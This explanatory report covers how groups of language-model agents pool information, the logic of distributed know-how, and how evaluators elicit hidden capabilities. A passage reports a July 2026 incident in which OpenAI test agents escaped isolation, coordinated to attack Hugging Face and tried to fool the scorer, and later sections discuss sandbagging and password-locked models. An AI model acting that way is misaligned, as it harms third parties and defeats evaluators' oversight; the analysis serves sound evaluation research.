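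The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4.1's 3.7% on the 18 tasks looks too low. Those tasks were three handmade ones and 15 picked at random. Groups of four GPT-4.1 agents had scored 23.3% on the three handmade tasks and 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks. If they scored the same on the handmade tasks again, those three alone would account for the entire 3.7%, and the groups must have failed the other 15 almost every time. That would be very unlikely with a random selection of tasks they usually solve about a third of the time, so the ordinary discussions in this experiment may have followed a different set-up. The paper doesn't explain the difference. But 92.6% is also far above 32.1%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the low baseline.

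### Why private facts stay private

Part of the reason is that more agents can mention a shared fact than a private one. In the evacuation task, each of the four agents has eight facts, seven of them shared. If each agent stated one of its facts at random, any given shared fact would come up in the first round about 41% of the time, compared with 12.5% for any given private fact. Repetition then makes the shared facts seem even more important.

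But chance alone doesn't explain the results. If each agent had sent 15 random messages, all four private facts would have come up in about 56% of discussions, yet GPT-4.1 answered correctly only 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds. According to Li and colleagues, weaker models agree too early, with messages like "I agree—let's choose East Town". Once the agents agree, they have no obvious reason to mention anything else. The best models identify facts that are new to them and request more.

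The prompt's instruction to keep each message to one or two sentences may also have contributed, because an agent with eight facts had to choose which to share. A developer building a real system might well allow longer messages.

Li and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-4.1 share more, using three tasks:

| Change | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Asking the agents to reason step by step | 22.2% |
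| Asking them to be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Telling them that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Telling them to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Asking one of the four to dissent | 49.2% |
| Giving every agent all the facts, with no discussion | 73.3% |

Agents told to share everything still scored far below the last row. That instruction conflicts with the one to be brief, which may have limited its effect. Longer discussions didn't reliably help either. The score was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, but the margins of error were 3 to 10 points, so the final drop could be chance.

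Dissent helped some models and hurt others. A single dissenter cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 88.9% to 30.6%. GPT-5-mini's groups never found the right answer without a dissenter, but found it 36.1% of the time when half the agents dissented.

The structured discussion worked much better than any of these instructions, and GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% with it. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain before voting. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

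Asking for a reason against the leading option suits these tasks unusually well, because they were generated under instructions to make the shared facts favour a decoy and the private facts undermine it. An agent looking for an objection to the decoy will therefore tend to find its own private fact. If the private facts supported the leading option or had nothing to do with it, the same request might bring out much less private information.

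### Larger groups

Li and colleagues also varied the number of agents, again with GPT-4.1.

| Agents | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

In the logic, adding members to a group never reduces its distributed knowledge. The table is consistent with this, because GPT-4.1 solved the tasks almost perfectly when given all the facts, whatever the number of agents. Discussion recovered less of that knowledge as groups grew. We should expect some decline if every private fact is necessary. If each agent independently had an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts would come out 51% of the time with three agents and 21% of the time with seven.

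The trend is only suggestive, since the larger groups had just five tasks each and groups of six did better than groups of five. The tasks also differed by group size, so harder tasks may account for some of the decline.

### Choosing who speaks next

If agents don't bring out their private facts unprompted, a program can decide whom to ask and what to ask for. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, published such a system in August 2026 and tested it on HiddenBench. Each round has four steps:

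1. Every agent reports how probable it considers each option.
2. The program measures the state of the discussion, including how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether they have become confident without much evidence.
3. A controller chooses what to request. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, reveal a new fact, or contribute after a long silence.
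4. The program picks the speaker. For challenges and explanations, it picks the agent that disagrees most with the group. For new facts, it picks the agent that has spoken least.

The controller never answers the question or supplies evidence. Babu and colleagues tried four versions of it, including one that used a language model and one that followed fixed rules. The fixed-rule version did best. Averaged over 12 models, agents using it gave the right answer on 83% of tasks, compared with 26% when they simply took turns. When the researchers removed one type of request at a time, removing the one for quiet agents hurt performance most. This fits the finding that the missing facts are the main problem.

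The system also has a statistical guarantee. The program scores each state of the discussion on such things as disagreement, repetition and length, then tries every available request in a separate branch and compares the resulting scores. In any given round, the controller's choice will probably score at most a certain amount worse than the best available request. The guarantee applies only to the discussion's score, so the answer can still be wrong. Trying every branch also takes several times as much computation as a reader would infer from the final transcript.

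The comparison with turn-taking may be flawed, because Babu and colleagues copied the turn-taking scores from earlier work that may have used a different set of tasks. Most of the copied scores fit a set of 65 tasks, while their own scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests a set of 45. Different task sets could not explain the whole difference, though, because the turn-taking groups would average only about 39% on the 45 tasks even if those included every task the groups solved.

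The same problem is more serious for the most striking claim in *Consilience*, that guided groups matched or beat agents with all the facts on 11 of the 12 models. The agents with all the facts averaged about 70%, but if the 45 tasks were the easier ones, those agents could have scored much higher on them. They also answered immediately, while the guided groups had several rounds to reconsider. On a second benchmark, about planning trips, even ordinary turn-taking beat the agents with all the facts, by 50% to 37%, so the advantage probably comes at least partly from the extra rounds. A fairer test would give every agent all the facts and let them discuss the question for as long as the guided groups did.

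### Which models the results cover

HiddenBench's results cover four model families and include no Claude, Grok or DeepSeek models. The models Li and colleagues name date from 2025 or earlier. The main results in *Consilience* add Phi-4, a Mistral model and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, all with open weights. Its appendix covers some closed models. Neither paper could include models released after August 2026.

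Newer models may share private facts more readily, but results so far give no simple way to predict how readily a model will share them. In *Consilience*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 95.4% when given all the facts and 43.1% after ordinary turn-taking, while the much smaller Mistral model scored 90.8% and 46.7%.

### The ceiling and the protocol

For plain facts, distributed knowledge is a ceiling on what a group can learn by talking. If the members exchange only true information that they already have, none of them can end up knowing a plain fact that wasn't distributed knowledge at the start. How close they get depends on the protocol, meaning the rules for who speaks, when, and about what. One can measure this as

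share of the gap closed = (after − before) / (with all the facts − before),

where each term is a percentage of correct answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 59% of the gap in ordinary discussion. Li and colleagues count a model as strong at collective reasoning if it closes more than 40% and also scores above 80% with all the facts.

A model's score when given all the facts is only an estimate of the ceiling. The model may overlook something in a long list, so a group that discusses the facts well can score higher without going beyond its distributed knowledge.

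A statement like "GPT-4.1 instances cannot pool their information" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the protocol. On the same 18 tasks, with the same facts, the instances scored 3.7%, 80.0% or 92.6% depending on the protocol. The two better protocols added no facts, so the improvement should be credited to the model together with a simple set of rules. Anyone who plans to rely on a group of instances should test it under the protocol it will actually use. To rule out that a group could work out something dangerous, a tester should at least try forced disclosure, because a failure in ordinary discussion may only mean that no instance mentioned the right fact.

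## From pooled facts to joint abilities

A group can share every relevant fact and still fail at a task. Capability tests often require a model to do something, such as repair a program, which takes more than facts. Logicians treat knowing how as distinct from knowing facts, and pooling works differently for it.

### Knowing that some plan works

*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) starts with a traveller at a fork in the road. She learns from a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. So she knows there is a road to prosperity but doesn't know how to get there.

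For a group G, the difference lies between the last two of these definitions:

- Can_G φ: some action open to G brings about φ, whatever everyone else does.
- D_G Can_G φ: in each world that no member of G can rule out, some action open to G brings about φ.
- Kh_G φ, "G knows how to achieve φ": a single action open to G brings about φ in all the worlds that no member of G can rule out.

D_G Can_G φ allows a different action for each world, while Kh_G φ requires one action that works in all of them.

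The following case adapts one of Naumov and Tao's. Three instances, a, b and c, must decide by majority vote whether to restore a database from the left-hand or the right-hand backup. One backup is sound and the other is damaged, and restoring the damaged one destroys the data. Instances a and b have read a notice that exactly one backup is sound. Only c has read the test log, which shows that the right-hand backup is sound.

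Together, a and b can decide the vote. Voting left works if the left backup is sound, and voting right works if the right one is, so they have distributed knowledge that one of their plans works. But neither vote works in both worlds. Splitting their votes doesn't work either, because it would leave the decision to c, and a plan counts only if it works whatever the others do. So even after telling each other everything they have read, a and b don't know how to restore the database.

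| Group | Can decide the vote | Knows which backup is sound | Knows that some plan of its own works | Knows how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| c alone | No | Yes | No | No |
| b and c | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Instance c has the information but only one vote. With b it has a majority as well.

The knowledge a and b have falls short of know-how only because the mistake is permanent. If restoring the damaged backup did no harm, they could try left and then right, and that plan would work in both worlds. Similarly, a model that knows only that one of ten settings will fix a fault knows how to fix it if it can safely try all ten.

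### What pooling adds

Naumov and Tao's logic covers actions that take one step. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, allow plans with several steps, where the group chooses each step according to what it knows by then. On their definition, a group distributedly knows how to achieve φ if there is a plan such that

- the plan uses only actions open to the group, and
- the group has distributed knowledge that the plan will come to an end and bring about φ.

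Pooling can therefore give a group new actions as well as new information. Two people can carry a heavy couch round a corner when neither could do it alone. If one mathematician knows how to prove a lemma and another knows how to prove a theorem from it, together they know how to prove the theorem. Members can also act separately at the same time, like two doctors who each treat a different illness.

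Liu and Wang's longer version of the doctors' case needs both kinds of pooling. Each doctor knows that the patient has a different one of two illnesses but isn't sure about the other. The right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient has both, so neither doctor knows what to prescribe. Their combined information leaves only the world where the patient has both illnesses, so together they know which pair of treatments will work.

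### Principles that fail for abilities

Knowing how obeys fewer principles than distributed knowledge does. In the table, G and H are groups with no member in common.

| Principle | For facts | For abilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the group knows, or knows how to achieve, is already true | D_G φ → φ holds | Kh_G φ → φ fails |
| One group can combine two results | D_G φ ∧ D_G ψ → D_G(φ ∧ ψ) holds | Kh_G φ ∧ Kh_G ψ → Kh_G(φ ∧ ψ) fails |
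| Two groups can combine their results | D_G φ ∧ D_H ψ → D_{G∪H}(φ ∧ ψ) holds | Kh_G φ ∧ Kh_H ψ → Kh_{G∪H}(φ ∧ ψ) fails |
| A larger group can do at least as much | Holds | Holds |

The first row fails because a doctor may know how to cure a patient who is still ill. The second row fails because achieving one goal can prevent the other. For example, someone with enough fuel for only one journey may know how to reach either of two towns but not both.

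The third row matters most for combining test results. We can't infer that a pair of instances can achieve both φ and ψ just because one can achieve φ and the other ψ. Liu and Wang give two reasons. The actions may conflict, as when one agent opens a door that another is closing. The plans may also take different numbers of steps, so there may be no moment when both goals hold. In Naumov and Tao's logic this inference is valid, because all the actions end together after one step and any combination is possible.

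In both logics, adding members to a group never removes an ability, because the group can still use its old plan while the new members do nothing. Teams of language models, however, often get worse as they grow, as the experiments below show.

### What it takes to carry out a plan

Distributed knowing how requires only that a suitable plan exists, even if no one has found it. In the logic, anyone who knows the rules of chess and has a winning position in front of them knows how to win. Distributed knowing how describes what the group could do if it planned perfectly so, like distributed knowledge of the factors of a 600-digit number, it is an upper bound.

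After finding a plan, agents also have to coordinate to carry it out. The lemma has to come before the theorem, and the two movers have to lift at the same time. Agents that edit the same program need an up-to-date view of it, or one agent's change may undo another's.

Each instance also needs enough room in its context for the plan, the results so far and messages from other instances. Naumov and Tao describe an agent that reaches one of two places it can't tell apart. If it remembers which way it turned, it knows where it is and what to do next; otherwise it knows that some choice is right, but not which one. An instance can lose know-how in the same way when early messages drop out of its context, even though its weights haven't changed.

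### Why a team might beat one agent

A team may outperform a single agent because it uses more computation, divides the work, or combines information that its members held separately. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that tests for it |
|---|---|
| More computation | One agent with the original budget against one agent with the whole team's budget |
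| Division of labour | A team against one agent with the same documents and the same total budget |
| Pooled information | The same team with and without messages, when its members hold different documents |

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and the same limit on total steps. In an "independent" team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a "decentralised" team, the agents debated with one another, and in a "centralised" team, one agent coordinated the others. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for four sets of tasks. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's reported relative changes.

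| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | 34.7 | about 32 |
| Office work | 62.9 | about 56 | 66.4 | about 62 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |

On financial analysis, the independent team, whose agents did not communicate, gained about 20 of the 28 points by which the centralised team beat one agent. Most of the benefit therefore came from working in parallel, and at most 8 points came from coordination and the exchange of findings. On web research, teams that communicated did far better than the independent team but at best slightly better than one agent.

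Every kind of team did much worse at planning than a single agent. To make an object in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, though only the crafting agent was necessary. Each agent in a team also had fewer steps to work with.

Most teams did somewhat worse than one agent on two further sets of tasks, software repairs and command-line work, but each set had only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although the decentralised team's small gain on office work is an exception. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, calls the threshold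 a practical rule for choosing between arrangements, not a universal principle.

The budgets were only roughly equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The extra turns also make the planning result more striking, because the centralised team worked longer and still succeeded half as often.

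### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more closely. They capped the total number of tokens that an agent or team could use for thinking, and tested both on questions that require several facts. A sequential team split each question into steps and passed messages from one step to the next. In a debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. An ensemble produced several separate answers and a judge chose one. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the percentages of correct answers were:

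| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team had room for useful reasoning. At every higher budget, Tran and Kiela found a single agent either best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. However, they counted any two systems with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, and such systems can still differ significantly. With Gemini-2.5-Pro on the harder questions, for example, debate scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens and a single agent 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to think longer raised its score to 45.5%.

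A cap also doesn't guarantee equal token use. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote about twice as much visible thinking in the sequential team as it did alone. The team answered 29% of the harder questions correctly, against 33% for one agent. But it solved 72 of the 786 questions the single agent got wrong, so it was not simply a weaker version of the same system.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data-processing inequality, which also limits how much we can learn from repeated samples. It implies that the messages agents write can't contain more information about the right answer than the context they were written from. The argument assumes that the single agent has the full context. It also compares the best possible uses of the context and the messages, but a model with a limited budget may do better with a short, well-chosen message than with a long document.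 When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequential team outperformed the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better.

Every agent in these teams could see the whole question, so the teams had no private information to pool. The experiment therefore tests division of labour, not how much a team gains when its members have read different things. The hidden profile tasks do test this, and in them groups usually did worse than one agent with all the facts. But sometimes no single agent can have all the facts. Describing its own research system in 2025, Anthropic reported that teams work well when the information exceeds one context window or the work divides into parallel parts. It considered them a poor fit for work with many dependencies, such as most coding.

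### Teams that write code

Experiments on coding support that assessment. *CooperBench* (2026) assigned two related features of a program either to one agent or to two agents that could communicate. The single agent did better with every model. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

If each extra agent added a part that had to work, some of that decline would occur even without any failure of teamwork. If the parts succeeded independently, a success rate of 68.6% with two agents would fall to about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, so the parts probably also interfered with one another.

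*The Specification Gap* (2026) separates missing information from poor coordination. Two agents that wrote different parts of the same program scored 25 to 39 percentage points below a single agent. The pair had to guess how the program set up its data, while the single agent could see the setup code. Agents tended to fail when they made incompatible choices, such as storing the data as a list in one part and a dictionary in the other. Letting agents see the setup code accounted for 11 to 15 points and coordination for another 16 to 20, so pooling the facts would have closed less than half of the gap.

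Messages alone may not help much either. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies agents that receive separate requests from different developers, so the work is divided from the start. A single agent given all the requests solved most of the tasks, while agents working in parallel did substantially worse. Letting the parallel agents communicate closed only a small part of the gap and used more tokens.

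### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes how they worked together. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

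According to the report, when one agent posted a discovery and another confirmed it, hundreds of others dropped their existing work to build on it. Agents also assigned work to each other. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received tasks that traced back to a single coordinator.

Some of the group's actions resemble moving the couch. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test, and others used the results. An agent working alone would have gained little from an experiment that ended its run. The agents also developed rules for managing the systems they shared, though these rules sometimes gave way to conflict.

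The message board could spread mistakes as well as discoveries. For example, the agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put a great deal of effort into getting around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

METR judged that the group reached milestones even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It also said that nobody ran the experiments needed to measure how hard those milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer, but they didn't find one during the period METR examined.

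The incident is therefore weak evidence of what a single instance can do. An agent that completed a late step may have needed findings from dozens of others, so its success isn't evidence that it could have done the whole task. The group's success also doesn't show that a lone agent would have failed. With hundreds of agents, a rare discovery becomes likely even if none of them communicate. If each of 700 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of making it, at least one would do so about 97% of the time. Messages would then explain only how the discovery spread through the group.

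Separating these explanations would require testing a similar number of agents that can't message each other, and a single agent with the group's total budget. It would also help to give one agent the group's findings and see how far it gets alone. METR couldn't run such tests on the main model involved because it had no access to that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

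## Information supplied by the evaluator

Evaluators usually know the answers to their own questions, and some of that knowledge can reach the model through the test. A correct answer after a hint shows only that the model can answer when given that hint. Similarly, when an agent finishes a task using other agents' findings, this shows only that it can finish the task when given those findings.

In the logic's terms, the evaluator has then joined the group. Let a be the model under a plain question, e the evaluator and φ the right answer. Because e knows φ, the larger-groups principle gives D_{a,e} φ whatever the model knows. The pair has distributed knowledge of the whole answer key even if the model's weights are random numbers, so what matters is how much of the key the evaluator passes on. If a prompt contains a true hint s, the model can also rule out every world where s is false. For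 plain facts, then,

the model can conclude φ from the hint if and only if K_a(s → φ).

Suppose a model can't tell whether Paris or London hosted the 1900 Olympics. If the prompt reveals that the city starts with P, the model can work out that it was Paris. This shows that it knew "if the city starts with P, it is Paris", which is much less than knowing the host.

Other hints only make a stored fact easier to reach, as the list of nine kings did for the tenth king of Nepal. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "assistance" for both kinds of hint, defining it as a change in the input that reduces the work a system needs, or improves its results, while its stored state stays the same. An evaluator can't tell from a higher score alone which kind of help the model received.

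### The first piece of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a very small hint they call First-Token Cueing. They started the model's response with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Psychologists do something similar when they give the first sound of a word to a person who can't quite recall it.

The test covered 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and three sets of English trivia questions. The main results use only answers of at least two tokens, because the hint would give away the whole of a one-token answer. In every model, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. It also made some correct answers wrong.

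| Model | Wrong without the hint | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5,936 of 12,253 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Would any opening have helped? Sok and colleagues tried several others:

- A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average.
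- A plausible but wrong token, taken from the model's own likely candidates, lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by 7 to 15 points. The right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions.
- The phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B by less than a point.

These controls show that the token has to be the right one, but not that the model knew the answer, because a right first letter would also help someone who was guessing, and a wrong one would mislead them.

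The supplied token can carry a lot of information. If it was the model's r-th most likely opening, the model assigned it a probability of at most 1/r, so it provides at least log₂ r bits. For a token outside the model's top thousand, that is about 10 bits or more. The hint still corrected just under a third of the errors where the right token ranked that low, compared with about two-thirds where it ranked second to fifth.

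### Crossing the hints

Sok and colleagues designed a crossed test to separate the model's knowledge from information in the hint. They used questions where the first token of the correct answer was not among the model's own leading candidates, and paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two places or two people. They tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer, matching the pairs so that the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely beforehand. A question whose answer is Paris might get the first token of "Paris" in one trial and the first token of "London" in another.

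Every token was the right hint for one question and the wrong hint for another. This cancels out the token's own effects, which matters because a token like "Leon" tends to lead to "Leonardo" whatever the question.

If the hint acted only as information, a model should continue both openings with equal confidence. The four models tested continued the right one more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. If a model always favoured the right opening when it recognised it and otherwise favoured either at random, these figures would mean that it recognised the right opening on roughly 20% to 33% of questions.

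Even a preference for the correct opening may not mean that the model knows the answer. A model that knows only that a painter was Italian will find an Italian-looking opening easier to continue. Using narrower answer types reduced the preference only slightly in Llama-3.1 8B, but no set of types can exclude all such partial knowledge. The models also changed their original answers about as often after a wrong hint as after a right one, so a change of answer reveals little about what they knew.

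Sok and colleagues call the errors that a model corrects after a hint "cue-recoverable" because the hint comes from the answer key, so a correction alone doesn't show that the model had encoded the fact. They looked for separate evidence by letting the models reason without a hint, 16 times per question. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one attempt was right on 77% of the cue-recoverable errors, compared with 59% of all errors. This supports their view that many of these errors are failures of recall, but the difference is moderate, and almost a quarter of the cue-recoverable errors lack this evidence.

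The model also couldn't replace the evaluator in selecting correct answers. Starting Llama-3.1 8B's answers with each of 36 possible first characters and keeping the one it was most confident in helped about as much as an ordinary search for likely answers. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model's confidence was usually highest for the opening it would have produced anyway.

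### Choosing a prompt by its results

An evaluator can also let the answers in without putting any of them in a prompt. Suppose they try m prompts on the same questions and report only the best score. Let A be the right answers and J the number of the chosen prompt. The choice depends on A, but it has only m possible values, so

I(A; J) ≤ H(J) ≤ log₂ m,

where H(J), the entropy of J, is the average number of bits needed to say which prompt won. Choosing among m prompts can therefore import up to log₂ m bits about the answers.

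Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers. If each of eight prompts tells the model to give a different set, one of them will score 100%. Choosing that prompt takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is all the information in the three answers, so the evaluator has answered the questions and the model has only repeated the result.

Realistic prompts don't dictate answers, but chance can have a similar effect. Suppose a model knows nothing about 20 yes-or-no questions, so each new wording of the prompt produces 20 random answers.

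| Prompts tried | Most the choice can import | Expected best score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 10.0 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 13.9 |
| 128 | 7 bits | 15.6 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 16.9 |

An evaluator who reported only the winner of 1,024 prompts would credit an ignorant model with about 85%.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. On 20 new questions, we would expect the model to get 10 right with the winning prompt, because its success on the old ones was luck. If a prompt won because it helps the model, for instance by asking it to work through each problem in writing, most of the improvement should carry over.

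The second set of questions has to stay separate. An evaluator who dislikes the new score and tries more prompts is then using both sets to choose prompts. Two questions may also test the same fact in different words, in which case success on one is evidence about success on the other.

Claims about a single fact are harder to protect from information supplied by the evaluator, since there are no other questions to score. An evaluator can choose prompts using similar facts and then use them unchanged on the fact being tested. Choosing from m prompts separately for each question is riskier, because each choice can add log₂ m bits. On a yes-or-no test, one prompt that makes the model say yes and another that makes it say no are enough to "elicit" every correct answer. As with repeated sampling, the risk is much smaller for answers that are hard to guess.

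### Does training reveal or teach?

Further training can give a model far more information than a choice of prompt can. An evaluator who trains a model on examples may make an existing ability easier to use or create a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't determine which has happened. Good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it could already do.

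Training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning supply different amounts of information. A demonstration gives the model every token of an answer. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most about one bit per attempt, and the model has to produce the right answer before the reward can reinforce it. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted two-digit secrets in the answers to some training examples. Training on demonstrations stored 92% of the secrets' information, and reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed them.

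Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure in bits what training adds. If a model gives the right answer probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, so an unexpected answer is expensive. Let ℓ_i be the cost of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and let L be the average cost of an answer to a new question once training is over. For n examples,

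excess description length = (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n) − nL.

Suppose four answers take 10, 6, 3 and 1 bits in turn, 20 in total, and the final model needs 1 bit per new answer, or 4 bits for four. Training has then added 20 − 4 = 16 bits. If each of the four had taken 10 bits and new answers still took 10, training would have added zero bits, even if the model could now recite all four. The measure counts only what carries over to new answers, just as scoring a prompt on new questions does.

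According to Donoway and colleagues, a model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability can start with the same score, but the hidden ability may need very little data to appear. No fixed number of examples separates the two cases, because one example can provide a lot of information. If a model can decode a thousand ciphers but hasn't been given the one a test uses, a single decoded message may be enough to identify it.

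### Reinforcement learning and factual recall

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewards can bring out facts that a model has stored but rarely states. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions without written reasoning. The reward depended only on whether a separate judge model accepted the answer.

They trained on up to 10,000 questions, with five attempts at each question in each of eight rounds. At one bit per attempt, that could supply up to 400,000 bits about the answers, so success on the training questions would prove little. Yang and colleagues therefore removed every test question they could find that asked for the same fact as a training question. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this left 3,300 of 3,610. The results on that set, in per cent, were:

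| Model | Before | After training on demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 34.1 |

Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from each original model to test whether it could already produce the newly recalled facts. Among the questions a model had failed when it gave its single most probable answer, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and about 84% of those with at least 65. It also corrected 6% to 13% of those with no correct samples. With 256 samples per question, the original models came close to the trained ones.

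The pattern suggests that training mostly made rare right answers common. The model never trained on the tested facts, so the evaluator can't have supplied them directly. Even 128 wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks a fact.

But part of the gain may come from grading. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the first hundred and 59 of the second, while people accepted 56 and 64. The improvement is therefore 14 points by the judge's grading and 8 by the human graders'. The samples are small, but they suggest that the models also learned to phrase answers in a way the judge would accept. Some facts that seemed never to appear in 128 samples may have appeared in a form that the judge rejected.

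SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, was an exception. The original models got only 4% to 5% right, and no kind of training made much difference, probably because there were too few right answers to reward.

### Abilities behind a password

Researchers rarely know for certain what a model could do before they trained it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues addressed this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's known best performance.

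The password improves the answers without containing any information about them. It rules out none of the worlds in which the answers differ, so the evaluator has added nothing to what the pair knows. Success with the password is evidence of the model's own ability, although only someone who has the password can use that ability.

Training often worked as well as the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one example, so such a large gain is good evidence that it already had the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less information about what the evaluator wants.

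Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were. Training with rewards and no demonstrations could also work, but it often failed when the locked model's visible answers were so bad that there were almost no successes to reinforce. Elicitation may therefore fail because of the method used, even when the model has the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues used different problems for elicitation and final scoring, which guards against counting memorised answers.

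Later research gives reasons for caution about what these tests measure. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one correct demonstration again restored the full performance of every model that was hiding an ability. But when testers treated an unusually large gain as a sign of hiding, the method was only somewhat effective and risked flagging models that weren't hiding anything, because ordinary models can also improve a lot with training.

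Password-locked models may also be too easy to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if nearly any method works on a test model, success is better evidence of a weak lock than of a strong method. The experimenter must also confirm that the training meant to hide the ability didn't destroy it. In an experiment, the password makes this easy to check, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that an evaluator who already knows the password doesn't need elicitation. A method meant for real models has to work without the password.

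### Too little help

An evaluator who asks only plain questions, with no hints, examples or choice of prompt, to avoid supplying information would often understate what people can get from the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, that models often fail a plain question but succeed with tools or a better set-up. Missing a dangerous ability could lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

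Greenblatt and colleagues allow only "reasonable" prompts, meaning prompts that don't themselves provide the ability. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. This definition suits a model that people can use only through prompts, but it is too narrow for one whose weights anyone can download, because those users can train it on their own examples, and one good example may be enough.

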